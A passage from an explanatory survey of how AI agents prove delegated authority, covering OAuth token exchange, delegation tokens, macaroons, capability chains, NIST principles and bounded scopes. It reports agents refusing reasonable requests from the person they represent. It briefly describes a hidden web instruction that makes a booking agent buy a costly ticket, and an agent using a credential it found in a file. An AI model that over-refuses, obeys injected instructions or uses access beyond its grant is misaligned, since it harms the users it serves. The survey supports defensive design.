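| Qwen3-30B | 60.2% | 67.5% | +2.1 to +12.5 |

Only Qwen3-30B clearly improved, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly got worse. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower when job titles contradicted the authority levels, for example when an intern had the final say. This suggests it was relying partly on its own assumptions about seniority. Correct information about who is speaking is therefore not enough if the model can still misapply it.

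Too much caution can also make an agent less helpful to the people it should serve. In a test where only some users could see confidential information, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protecting it but 60.4 for helping the people entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1 on the same measures. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) found a similar trade-off in agents that represent one person in dealings with another, such as a seller whose lowest price the agent must keep secret. Nine of the 13 models did fairly well, but three failed in more than half of the trials, mostly by refusing reasonable requests from the person they represented. Prompts and training that reduced leaks made such refusals more common.

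Code outside the model can apply a priority rule more consistently, if somebody has written one. *Harness-MU* (2026) gives each user a fixed profile and uses a declared function, Auth(u, s), which returns 1 if user u has permission in state s and 0 otherwise. The function can settle a dispute between an executive and an intern if the organisation has ranked them, but it could return 1 for both of the two managers. The organisation would then need a further rule, such as holding the report until they agree. That would be sensible for most reports but harmful if the report were an urgent safety warning. Yang and colleagues caution against using seniority as the default. They argue that authority should come from explicit policy on matters such as ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest the result.

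Few of these ideas have had much testing. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to September 2026 in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* and found 118 examples of risk across 58 studies. Of the 118, 21 concerned breakdowns of authority or control over resources, and only 32 came with a response that someone had built or tested. These counts show what researchers have studied and don't measure how common the problems are in use. Existing systems can tie users and roles to permission records and rank instructions by the sender's authority. More general methods for resolving conflicts, including some from social choice theory (the mathematical study of combining people's preferences), are still proposals. Chen and colleagues also found no demonstrated way to reliably stop an invalid approval from leading to a consequential action.

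Better attribution also reduces privacy. To keep track of who gave each instruction, an assistant may have to store more about everyone who uses it, including people who made only a passing remark. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring how much of this information a system retains, and whether those people can inspect, correct or limit it.

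## Delegation tokens: extending OAuth to name both the user and the agent

Kodathala's gateway can protect an agent's tools because one organisation runs the gateway, the tools and the policy. But an agent that books a flight deals with an airline, which runs its own systems and has no access to that policy. The airline needs to check for itself who sent the agent and what that person allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting this information in tokens based on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a related standard that lets people sign in to a website with an account from another service.

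### How OAuth and OpenID Connect work

South and colleagues explain OAuth with an online calendar that wants to read a user's itinerary from an airline. If the user, Alice, gave the calendar her airline password, it could do anything she can do on her account. With OAuth she can let it read the itinerary and nothing else:

1. The calendar sends Alice's browser to an authorization server, which is the service that issues tokens.
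2. Alice logs in there and sees what the calendar is asking for. The request lists one or more scopes, which are short labels such as `itinerary.read`. The airline decides what each label permits.
3. If she approves, the server sends the calendar a temporary code. The calendar proves its own identity to the server and trades the code for an access token.
4. The calendar presents the token to the airline's itinerary service, which checks that the token is genuine and in date and that its scope covers the request.

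Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). A JWT is a short list of labelled facts, called claims, digitally signed by the server that issued it, so the airline can check it without contacting anyone. Other tokens are strings with no readable content, so the airline has to ask the authorization server what each one permits.

OAuth deals with permission, and OpenID Connect adds a standard way to establish who the user is. An OpenID Provider, such as Google, logs Alice in and issues an ID token with information about her. Other sites can check the token with the provider.

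An agent could replace the calendar in these steps without any change to the standards. But South and colleagues want the airline to be able to verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person granted the permissions it is using. An ordinary access token may not show whether the caller is an agent.

### The three tokens in the proposal

In the design by South and colleagues, Alice first logs in to her OpenID Provider and registers her agent there. A company that supplies agents could register each one automatically when a customer creates it. Three tokens then describe the relationship.

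The user ID token is the ordinary OpenID Connect token for Alice, unchanged.

The agent-ID token describes the agent. It must contain a unique identifier and can also list the agent's abilities, known limitations and links to other systems. South and colleagues give the example of a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as though it had a doctor's abilities and gives it a patient's records, including a video assessment. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. An agent-ID token stating that the agent could not process video would have let the portal request a human review of the recording.

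The delegation token links the user token and the agent token. It contains a reference to each, such as a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the token's contents), an expiry time, and any limits Alice has set. It can also include a summary of the agent's goal, an address for checking whether Alice has withdrawn the grant, and an address for logging what the agent does. Alice signs the delegation token herself, and a service checks her signature and confirms that the references match a valid user token and a valid agent token, so a thief could not attach her delegation to a different agent.

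In ordinary OAuth, the authorization server signs the access token, and the airline relies on the server to report accurately what Alice approved. Alice's own signature could be better evidence, but how much better depends on who controls the signing key. If her software signs automatically whenever an agent asks, the signature shows little about what she read or understood.

South and colleagues acknowledge that Alice may also have to sign in separately for each service her agent uses, as people do when they set up a new email program. Her OpenID Provider can also see which services her agents contact and could use this to profile her. Verifiable Credentials, a standard for signed statements that the holder can present directly, would reduce the tracking and let her reveal only the facts a service needs. But OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens,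 and systems based on Verifiable Credentials would need to build an equivalent that works at scale. South and colleagues expect combinations of the two to be the most practical.

### Turning a sentence into an access rule

The delegation token can carry limits, but Alice would probably state hers in ordinary language. South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which limits the agent to certain tasks, such as drafting a financial report, from resource scoping, which limits the files, tools or services it may use. They recommend enforcing limits on resources because an administrator can list and group resources, and conventional software can then block access to them even if an attacker has tricked the model. Tasks are harder to describe precisely enough for software to enforce.

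Their method has three steps:

1. The user writes an instruction, for example that the agent may read and write in directories about "projectAlpha" but may not open financial folders.
2. A language model converts this into a formal policy. In the example, it lists the projectAlpha resources and denies access to a folder called "financials2023".
3. The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

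The language model is therefore involved only in writing the policy, and ordinary software applies it afterwards. That is an advantage over telling the agent to stay away from financial folders, since the agent might not comply. But the policy itself can be wrong, and South and colleagues left it to later work to measure how reliably a model translates such instructions. They expect reviewers to miss subtle errors, especially in long policies. Policies also go out of date. For example, a rule that denies only "financials2023" will not cover a "financials2024" folder added later inside a projectAlpha directory. And an attacker who can influence the model during the translation could obtain a policy that permits more than the user meant.

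The same method can pass limits from one agent to another. In a second example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes its own permissions in plain English. The accounting agent replies with a precise version of those permissions, which grants read-only access to the total amount and vendor name in the "transactions2025" dataset. Either the user or the first agent then approves this version. If the agent approves it, one model is checking another's interpretation of what the user allowed, without human review.

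### Alice's flight, field by field

South and colleagues describe what their tokens should contain but don't specify an exact format. OAuth's token exchange standard, by Jones and colleagues, defines a format for naming a user and a series of agents, so it is easier to work through in detail.

Suppose Alice has to travel for work. Her company runs a travel assistant, which passes the booking to a sub-agent at a travel agency. The airline accepts tokens from the company's authorization server. When the sub-agent contacts the airline, it presents a token with these contents, slightly simplified:

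```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "airline-bookings",
  "exp": 1796466600,
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "flights.search flights.book",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "travel-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer, here the company's authorization server |
| `aud` | The audience, meaning the service that should accept the token |
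| `exp` | The expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:30 UTC on 5 December 2026 |
| `sub` | The subject, Alice, on whose behalf the agents are acting |
| `scope` | What the token permits: searching for flights and booking them |
| Outer `act` | The current actor, the travel agency's booking agent |
| Inner `act` | The previous actor, the company's travel assistant |

The most recent agent is on the outside and the earliest is the most deeply nested. The token is created through an exchange. The travel assistant passes the token it has from Alice to the booking agent. The booking agent sends that token to the company's server as the `subject_token`, which identifies whom the request is for, along with its own token as the `actor_token`, which identifies who will be acting. The server checks both. Alice's token may also include a `may_act` claim naming the agents allowed to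 act for her, and the server can check the booking agent against it before issuing the new token. If the booking agent had sent only Alice's token, the result would have been impersonation, and the airline would have seen only Alice's name.

| Statement | Can the airline verify it? |
|---|---|
| The company's server issued this token and nobody has altered it | Yes, from the signature |
| The token is for this airline and has not expired | Yes |
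| The booking agent is acting for Alice | Yes, if the airline trusts the company's server |
| The program presenting the token is the booking agent | Only if the token is tied to a key that the agent must prove it holds |
| The travel assistant handled the request earlier | Only on the server's word |
| Alice wants this flight at this price | No |

The standard allows bearer tokens, which, like API keys, work for anyone who holds them. Tying the token to a secret key would stop a thief who had copied only the token, because using it would also require the key.

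The travel assistant's place in the chain is harder to prove, because the airline did not deal with it and the token does not carry its signature. A poorly run or compromised company server could add or remove a name, and the airline could not tell.

### Proving the earlier steps

Several drafts from 2026 try to fill this gap. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that passes from A to B to C to D. Even if each exchange is valid, D has no standard way to check the whole path. Their June draft gives each workflow a permanent identifier and adds an agent to the chain only when it acts towards the next service, not when it merely receives a token.

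The draft offers two levels of evidence. At the "declared" level, the authorization server vouches for the chain. At the "verified" level, each actor also signs a statement about its own step, and the token carries a running record that links each step to the ones before it. With either level, an organisation can reveal the whole chain, selected members, or only the current actor. A company reviewing a secret merger, for instance, may not want an outside service to learn which advisers' systems handled the request.

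For Alice's booking, a verified chain would let the airline or an auditor confirm that the travel assistant had taken part. But each token records only one path of delegation. If the assistant mistakenly gave the job to two booking agents, each could hold a valid token with an accurate chain and buy her a ticket. Someone would have to compare the two tokens to see what had happened. Preventing the second purchase would require checking what the agents had already done.

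Other drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth, pursue the same goal in different ways. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) describes independently signed evidence of earlier steps. A companion draft has each actor sign both its own participation and the target it authorized. *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026) adds a separate `delegation_chain` claim. Anyone can submit a draft, and drafts expire after six months. An airline that adopted one of these formats today might find that its partners had chosen another.

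### Kinds of delegation

The `scope` field gives Alice only one way to limit her agent. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes more, comparing delegation to a contract that defines who may act for whom and on what terms.

| Kind | What it means | Alice's version |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The agent has all the delegator's authority | The agent can do anything on her airline account |
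| Scoped | The agent has part of that authority | It can book flights but not change her personal details |
| Conditional | The authority applies only in stated circumstances | It can book only from inside the company network |
| Temporal | The condition concerns time | It can book until Friday |
| Depth-bounded | The agent can pass the authority on only a fixed number of times | It can use one sub-agent, which cannot appoint another |
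| Group | Several principals must agree | Alice and her manager must both approve |

Alice could combine some of these, for example by letting the agent book flights only, and only until Friday. Ibrahim and Li compare full delegation to impersonation because it leaves the agent's authority unrestricted, but they still want every agent to have its own identity.

OAuth can express scoped delegation and expiry times, but Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents are fixed when the server issues it, while the circumstances may change. They instead keep delegations in a central graph and consult it whenever an agent asks for access. A folder is open to H ∪ (S ∩ D), where H is the people who may view it, D is the agents those people have delegated to (directly or through other agents), and S is the agents with a current session in the part of the organisation the folder belongs to. In their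 example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. When the hour is up, the agent drops out of D and loses access without anyone having to find and cancel a token.

The rule guarantees that someone allowed to view the folder has delegated to the agent, but not that the agent is currently working for that person. Suppose Bob shares an agent with a colleague who isn't allowed to view the folder. While working for the colleague, the agent might still pass the check because of Bob's delegation, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem again. Giving the agent a separate identity for each user would avoid this.

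Group delegation is also less developed than the list suggests. The graph has no general way to count approvals, so another trusted program has to confirm that enough people have agreed before the delegation enters the graph. The design also assumes one central authority that every agent can reach, which is a bigger limitation for Alice. Her company could plausibly run one for its own agents, but an airline is unlikely to consult the company's graph before each sale, so some kind of token would probably still have to pass between them.

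### The case for existing standards

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for adapting existing standards. The group includes people from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI, Okta and Ping Identity. They argue that many teams are inventing solutions in isolation, unaware that suitable ones exist, and that this will produce incompatible systems and waste decades of work on identity. They treat an agent as a workload (a running program), and organisations already know how to give workloads identities and short-lived credentials. Using existing standards first would also show where they fall short, so new work could focus on those gaps.

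Some of their rules would have made a difference in earlier cases. They advise against permanent API keys and prohibit giving the language model access to credentials, whereas at PocketOS the model could read a token in a file and use it. They also treat it as bad practice for a tool to forward the token it received to another service. The tool should exchange it for a new token intended for that service.

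Their argument is strongest where agents resemble other software. An agent needs to prove its identity and renew its credentials much as any cloud program does, so there is little reason to invent a new method for that. The argument is weaker on translating an agent's task into permissions, which a conventional program's developer can usually do in advance. Kasselman and colleagues, who call the task a "mission", leave this translation out of scope. South and colleagues addressed it with a language model and a human reviewer.

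Opinion seems to favour evolving the current standards over replacing them. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads identity work at the US standards agency NIST, said that respondents to its consultation were divided but that more of them held this view, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Many companies in this field sell products based on the current standards, so they have experience with them and a commercial interest in the outcome.

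### Where the standards stand

Version 03 of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues appeared in July 2026. By 9 September the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted it and replaced it with a group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a good deal. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an August draft from Anthropic, already applies the framework to platforms that run many agents for each customer.

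The draft puts Alice in the `sub` claim, as token exchange does, but identifies the agent in `client_id`, a claim for the application that requested the token. The sample token above identifies the agent in `act` instead. Both are legitimate, but McGuinness's proposed profile is meant to remove this kind of inconsistency.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data, bases its authorization on the OAuth 2.1 draft. Ibrahim and Li point out that version 2.1 improves security but leaves delegation and scopes unchanged. Companies are also starting to add ID-JAG, an OAuth extension, to MCP servers, according to ITmedia's *今の認証セキュリティでAIエージェントの普及を支えられるか 米Oktaなどが推進する2つの標準プロトコルとは*. Okta, Ping Identity and Microsoft support the extension. With ID-JAG, an employer sets rules in its central login system, which checks the user and the application and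 issues a short-lived token for each task. This can replace API keys written into code and consent screens that employees approve too readily.

The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 white paper discussed many of the same topics. In March 2026, the foundation told NIST that people and agents expect fine-grained answers from identity systems whose use is still maturing (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

NIST moved from questions to principles during 2026. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how it might convey its intent, and how anyone could apply least privilege when its actions are hard to predict. It drew about 650 responses. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) discussed problems in early deployments. ITmedia's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊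 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* summarises them: people share their own credentials with agents, keys last too long, agents inherit all of a user's permissions, and users approve requests by reflex.

In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed with ten principles. Under them, each agent should be an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, and then a practice guide.

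### Whether naming the agents limits them

The main objection to this work is that listing names in a token neither reduces anyone's authority nor shows that the user wanted a particular action. The objection about authority is largely right for the token exchange standard, because `scope` sets the permissions and `act` only identifies the agents. A server may issue a narrower token at each exchange but doesn't have to.

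Suppose Alice's company lets the travel assistant search for flights but not buy them, while the booking agent may do both. The assistant asks the booking agent to buy a ticket. If the company's server issues the token shown earlier, the assistant has caused a purchase that it had no authority to make. The airline can see the assistant's name in the inner `act`, but Jones and colleagues include earlier actors for information only and prohibit services from using them in access decisions.

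The company's server sees both agents' tokens during the exchange, so it can prevent this by granting only the permissions they have in common. The assistant has {search} and the booking agent has {search, book}, so the new token would cover only {search} and the purchase would fail. Whoever configures the server decides whether it does this. Some capability tokens have this narrowing built in. The draft by Prasad and colleagues would also let a service take the delegation path into account, if the token discloses enough of it.

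Naming the current agent can still help to limit it, since the standard allows the airline to consider who is acting now. For example, the airline could let agents reserve seats but require customers to pay for them in person. The airline would have to write that rule itself, and could not apply it to a token that showed only Alice.

Proving what Alice wanted is harder. Say she asked for a flight to Lisbon for under €300, but the booking agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to buy a €1,900 ticket. Every field in the token stays the same, and every check the airline can make still succeeds. A verified chain would prove that both agents took part in the purchase, but not that Alice wanted it. Prasad and colleagues exclude the safety of a request's contents from their draft's scope, and warn in its security section that disclosing the chain does not prevent abuse of those contents.

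More detailed permissions would help. If the token included Lisbon and the €300 limit, the airline could refuse the expensive ticket. This works only if someone has translated Alice's request into the right fields and the airline enforces the limit. South and colleagues recognise enforcement as a weak point.

Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens, which fix the details of one transaction while it passes between a company's internal services. An attacker who stole such a token inside the airline could not use it to change the price. But if the booking agent had originally submitted €1,900, the token would protect that figure.

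The remaining option is to ask Alice. Kasselman and colleagues would have the authorization server send a request to her phone, and they do not accept a click in the agent's own window as authorization. This is sensible, because a compromised agent might show her one price and submit another. If the request includes the flight and the fare, her approval is good evidence that she wanted this purchase. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for such requests does not work well for confirmations in the middle of a task. Frequent requests would also bring back the problem of people approving without reading.

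NIST's August article mentions an alternative in which the user approves a "flight plan" in advance and software stops the agent if it departs from the plan. Alice would then make one careful decision instead of many hurried ones. The plan would have to anticipate ordinary complications such as a sold-out flight, or the agent would soon have to ask her again.

Few services can yet make this kind of check. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* describes a November assessment by Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank of how well existing public systems could answer the questions a government service should ask before letting an agent act. She rated them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action and partial at establishing whom the agent is acting for. She listed the ability to confirm that a specific action is within the agent's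 authority as "to be built".

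## Capabilities: authority carried by the request instead of looked up by identity

Delegation tokens establish who sent an agent and attach a scope to that identity. With capabilities, Hardy's answer to the confused deputy problem, the request instead carries proof that someone entitled to grant a permission has granted it. The service may not need to know who is presenting the request.

*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, argues for using capabilities with AI agents. It says services should stop asking "Who are you?" and start asking "Can you prove to me that this request is authorized?" The report was written for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, and is an early draft whose abstract is still a placeholder. The argument itself is old, and the report's editor, Alan Karp, was publishing on it in 2010.

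### The case against access lists

Suppose Alice owns a file, and the computer keeps a list of who may use it. She adds Bob. Bob now wants Carol to read the file too, but only Alice can change the list. If Alice is away, Bob can wait or, as Bucci and colleagues expect, give Carol his password. If Alice adds Carol, the log records Alice's change but not Bob's request. If Carol then misuses the file, Alice may not know who Carol is or who vouched for her. And if Carol works at another company, she first needs an account that Alice's computer recognises.

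People manage sharing better offline. Bucci and colleagues use Marc Stiegler's list of seven things that ordinary sharing allows. People can share without delay, share only part of what they have, let the recipient pass it on, combine permissions from several sources, take a permission back, know who is responsible for it, and do all this between organisations that don't trust each other.

Agents make the lists harder to maintain, because an agent may exist for only a few seconds. Administrators are likely to fall back on the long-lived identity of the user who started the agent, which gives it all of that user's authority. An agent with that much authority can easily become a confused deputy. With capabilities, the customer in Hardy's story would have handed the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler would have used that token to write there. The customer had no token for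 the billing file, so naming it would not have made the compiler write to it.

This protection depends on a narrow token. If one token covers a hundred files, the requester still has to name the file separately, and the old weakness returns. Bucci and colleagues therefore advise the holder of a broad token to derive a token for just the file it needs before making the request.

This criticism applies more to file permissions than to OAuth, which already lets Alice give an application part of her access. But under OAuth token exchange, Bob would still have to go back to the authorization server each time he wanted to pass on some of his access.

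### How a macaroon gets narrower

A macaroon is a token that any holder can restrict by adding conditions, known as caveats. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) introduced the design. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and a message. Nobody can feasibly recover the key from the code.

In a simplified version of their example, a storage service gives a forum site access to some blocks of data, and the forum lets one of its users read them:

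```
s0 = HMAC(K,  n)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "block is between 100 and 500")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation is read")
```

K is a secret key that only the storage service has, and n is a random identifier. The forum's macaroon contains n, the first condition and s1. To narrow it, the forum adds the second condition and computes s2 with s1 as the key. The forum then gives the user n, both conditions and s2, but keeps s1 to itself.

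The user can't remove the second condition, because that would require s1, which the user can't compute from s2. Adding a looser condition has no effect, since every condition must hold. When the user sends a request, the storage service recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s2, and checks the request against each condition. The forum narrowed the token without contacting the storage service.

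A caveat can also require confirmation from a third party. For example, the forum could require a login service to confirm that the user is Bob. The user would then get a second macaroon from the login service and present both macaroons to the storage service, which can check that the confirmation is genuine without learning Bob's name.

But checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone with K can also make new macaroons. This doesn't matter when the storage service checks its own tokens. But if a hotel had to check a grant from a customer's employer, it would need the employer's key and could then forge the employer's grants. Public-key signatures solve this. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which others can use to check signatures but not to create them.

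### Five hundred dollars until Friday

Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, defines a token of this kind for agents. Suppose Alice lets her travel assistant book travel for up to 500 dollars until Friday, and her company's server issues the first token. The assistant then gives a hotel agent up to 200 dollars for hotels. Slightly simplified, the two tokens look like this:

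| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Company's server | Travel assistant |
| Holder | Travel assistant's key | Hotel agent's key |
| Tools | Book flight, book hotel | Book hotel |
| Price | At most $500 | At most $200 |
| Expiry | Friday, 18:00 | Friday, 18:00 |
| Times passed on | 0 of a maximum of 1 | 1 of a maximum of 1 |
| Link to parent | None | Hash of the first token |

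The hotel agent sends both tokens with its booking. The hotel already has the company's public key, so it can check everything itself:

1. The company's signature on the first token is valid.
2. The key named in the first token signed the second one, and the hash matches.
3. The second token is no broader than the first. Hotel booking was among the permitted tools, 200 is less than 500, and the expiry is no later.
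4. The requested room costs no more than 200 dollars, and it is not yet Friday evening.
5. The hotel agent has signed this particular request with the private key that matches the second token.

In Niyikiza's notation, the third check is C(child) ⊆ C(parent), where C is the set of calls a token permits. If the hotel agent changed 200 to 400 in its own token, the assistant's signature would no longer match. The agent also could not use the first token, because it lacks the assistant's private key. The hotel does not have to contact Alice, the company or the assistant.

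But the chain does not limit Alice's total spending to 500 dollars. The price limit applies to each booking, so the hotel agent could book two rooms at 180 dollars each. The assistant could also let five agents spend 200 dollars each, and all five chains would pass. Niyikiza notes that the format doesn't control how many times an agent makes a permitted call. To enforce a total, the sellers, or whoever handles the payments, would have to check a shared record of what the agents have already spent. Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent reserve part of the shared limit before each purchase, so that two agents cannot both use the last of it. That would work, but the hotel could no longer decide on its own whether to accept a booking.

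### Designs for agents and what they cost

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which also uses public-key signatures. The first block of a token contains the original grant, and each agent that passes the authority on appends a signed block naming itself, the recipient, the narrower limits and the purpose. The last agent can add a block with the result and the cost, though by default nobody checks what it writes there. In Prakash's example, a budget is narrowed from 500 cents to 100. Prakash specifies that these budgets are ceilings, not running balances.

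The checks were fast in Prakash's tests, which ran on a single machine. Verifying a token that five agents had passed on took under a millisecond. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to tasks that averaged 2.7 seconds.

AIP also rejected all 600 attempts in a test of six kinds of attack. An ordinary signed JWT stopped four of the six. It has no rule against the other two, which were passing authority on too many times and leaving the purpose blank, so this part of the comparison mostly confirms that AIP enforces its own rules. An agent could still state a false purpose under AIP.

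*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses macaroons inside one organisation. A central server issues the first token, and the agents narrow it themselves. The service that receives the final token asks the server to check that the user and every agent listed in it have permission for the action. This deals with the earlier case in which a travel assistant that could only search got a booking agent to buy a ticket. But it assumes the agent software is honest, because each agent adds its own name to the token, and a malicious agent could add the name of a more privileged one instead.

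Narrowing a token in CAPMAS took about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for OAuth token exchange. In simulated chains of up to 25 agents, CAPMAS roughly halved the delay from delegation because the agents did not have to contact the server at every step. At present this saves little time overall, since a complete request in the prototype took 10.8 seconds on average and the language model accounted for about 10 of them.

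CAPMAS also chooses the initial permissions, using a small model that matches the user's request against descriptions of what each permission allows. On a set of 1,217 permissions, with a maximum of ten per request, the model selected every permission the task needed 90.9% of the time, but about three-quarters of the permissions it granted were unnecessary. Lowering the maximum to three cut the unnecessary share to 40%, but left a third of requests without a permission they needed. CAPMAS relies on the agents to narrow the token further, which an agent may not do if it has misunderstood its task or read a malicious instruction. In that case, the only firm limits are the initial set and the standing permissions of the user and the agents involved.

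### Stolen tokens and leaked keys

A bare capability works for anyone who holds it, as the PocketOS token did. Birgisson and colleagues reduce the risk by attaching conditions, such as a short lifetime or a restriction to one network address. Niyikiza's key binding is stronger, though it might not have protected PocketOS if the private key had been in the same file as the token.

Key binding also leaves a gap between agents. Neil (2026), a commenter on the IETF's OAuth mailing list, pointed out that the broader parent tokens remain valid after an agent narrows them, and that only the final token requires proof of the key. The hotel agent has a copy of the first token but can't use it at the hotel because it lacks the key. It could send the copy back to the travel assistant, which has the key. If the assistant treated the token as proof that the sender had 500 dollars of authority, it would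 become a confused deputy. The assistant should therefore require proof of the key from other agents too. The draft requires that proof only when an agent calls a tool.

Bucci and colleagues have a more basic worry, that a clever enough prompt may get an agent to reveal any secret it holds. This risk applies equally to identity credentials. Karp proposes an "Agent Policy Enforcer", a conventional program that keeps the secrets and uses them when the agent asks. The agent then has no key to reveal, but it can still ask the enforcer to use one for a bad purpose, so the enforcer needs rules about which requests to refuse, much like Kodathala's gateway.

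### Withdrawing a grant

If Alice cancels her trip on Wednesday, a hotel that checks tokens offline won't find out, and the hotel agent's token will work until Friday. Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the draft and accepts this limitation so that tokens can be checked without a server.

The other designs recover some control by requiring contact with a server. Prakash recommends tokens that last less than an hour. The assistant would have to keep fetching new ones, and the company could stop issuing them once Alice cancelled. In CAPMAS, the service checks with the central server before every action, so revocation takes effect immediately, but nothing works if the server is down. Sweeney (2026) proposes in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* that revocation cascade down the chain in real time, so that cancelling the assistant's authority would also cancel the hotel agent's.

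An hour's delay is probably acceptable for a hotel room, since the hotel can usually cancel the booking, but it would be much too long for an agent that can delete a database.

### Who acted, and who answers for it

Bucci and colleagues describe a nightclub where each member gets in with a personal secret code. If you tell a friend your code, the club can't tell which of you came in, and you can't shut your friend out without changing your own code. They call this impersonation. They define delegation as requiring that the service can tell who used a permission and that the giver can revoke each recipient's permission separately. Passing on a copy of a bare capability meets neither requirement.

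Responsibility can then pass back along the chain. Suppose Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol, and Carol to Dave. If Dave does something wrong, Alice holds Bob responsible, Bob holds Carol responsible, and Carol holds Dave responsible. Alice never needs to know who Dave is. This resembles how companies deal with subcontractors, and it requires no worldwide register of identities.

Tracking responsibility works less well when Dave is a program that runs for only four seconds. Bucci and colleagues admit that it has almost no benefit if the agent can't be punished, and they think it unfair to blame a user whose prompt was innocent. The chain still has some use in the hotel example, because the company's signature gives the hotel an organisation to complain to, whichever agent misbehaved.

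The signatures identify keys, which someone still has to connect to people. Niyikiza deliberately omits the `sub` field, which names the user in an ordinary OAuth token, because any agent in the chain could put any value there. The hotel can therefore confirm that the company authorised the booking, but not that it did so for Alice. A company that wants to show whom it acted for has to add that information and vouch for it separately.

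### What remains of the dispute

The two approaches are converging. Niyikiza builds on OAuth's existing formats. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a draft from Huawei, lets an OAuth application narrow its own token and pass it on without contacting the server. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) proposes a similar chain that is meant to converge with Niyikiza's design. Its September version builds the chain from ordinary OAuth access tokens and uses published status lists for revocation. Madden (2024) had already noted in *Macaroons* that macaroons can carry OAuth's standard fields as caveats, but gave the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them. That objection still holds, because Niyikiza's draft is an individual submission and expires on 17 December 2026 unless there is a new version.

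A hotel would check much the same things in a capability that names its holder's key as in an identity token that carries a 200-dollar limit. The main remaining disagreement is over who may pass authority on. With token exchange, a server approves each step, so Alice's company could refuse to let a particular subcontractor's agent take part, whereas with capabilities the holder decides. Bucci and colleagues argue that prohibiting delegation backfires, because a holder who can't delegate will share its key or relay the other party's requests, and both hide who acted. Niyikiza does allow a limit on the number of steps, but warns that setting it too low encourages agents to reuse broader tokens. Bucci and colleagues are probably right about employees. A ban is more likely to work on an agent that a company runs in a closed environment, where it can block the connections needed for relaying.

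Capabilities also don't remove the need for identity. The company has to verify that it is dealing with Alice before it issues the first token, and the hotel has to know whose public key it is relying on and whether that company pays its bills. The hotel doesn't have to identify every agent in between, which avoids considerable work when the agents are numerous and short-lived but matters little if a company runs three permanent agents and already has a login server.

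McGuinness accepts that an agent needs a user's authority and not the user's identity, but objects that a token carrying either one doesn't show whether the task is still wanted. In McGuinness's example, a finance chief's research agent is still collecting confidential figures at 2:05 p.m. for a presentation that the board approved at 2:00. Its token is valid and narrowly scoped, and every request is within that scope. No computer system recorded that the board had finished, so the agent received no signal to stop.

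## Bounded Agents: limits set by role, task and what has already been done

Checks on a single request and token, like those on McGuinness's research agent, also miss harm that takes two steps. An agent may have permission to read confidential files and to send mail outside the company. Neither action breaks a rule, but an agent that does both can leak a file.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, August 2026) proposes checking each action against what the agents have already done in the same session. Its gateway, which like Kodathala's sits between the agents and their tools, also limits each action by the agent's role and the task the user declared.

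### How a scope narrows

Muruaga writes a scope as S = (R, A, D, X). R is the set of resources an agent may use, A the types of action it may take, and D the classes of data it may handle. X lists pairs of action types that nobody may combine in one session. The gateway combines two scopes like this:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Each agent's scope is its parent's scope combined with the scope of its own role, or S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ). The combined scope keeps only the resources, action types and data classes that appear in both scopes, but it keeps every prohibition from either.

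Suppose Dana handles customer complaints. She gives the work to an orchestrator, an agent that plans a task and divides it up. The orchestrator gives the letters to a sub-agent.

| | R | A | D | X |
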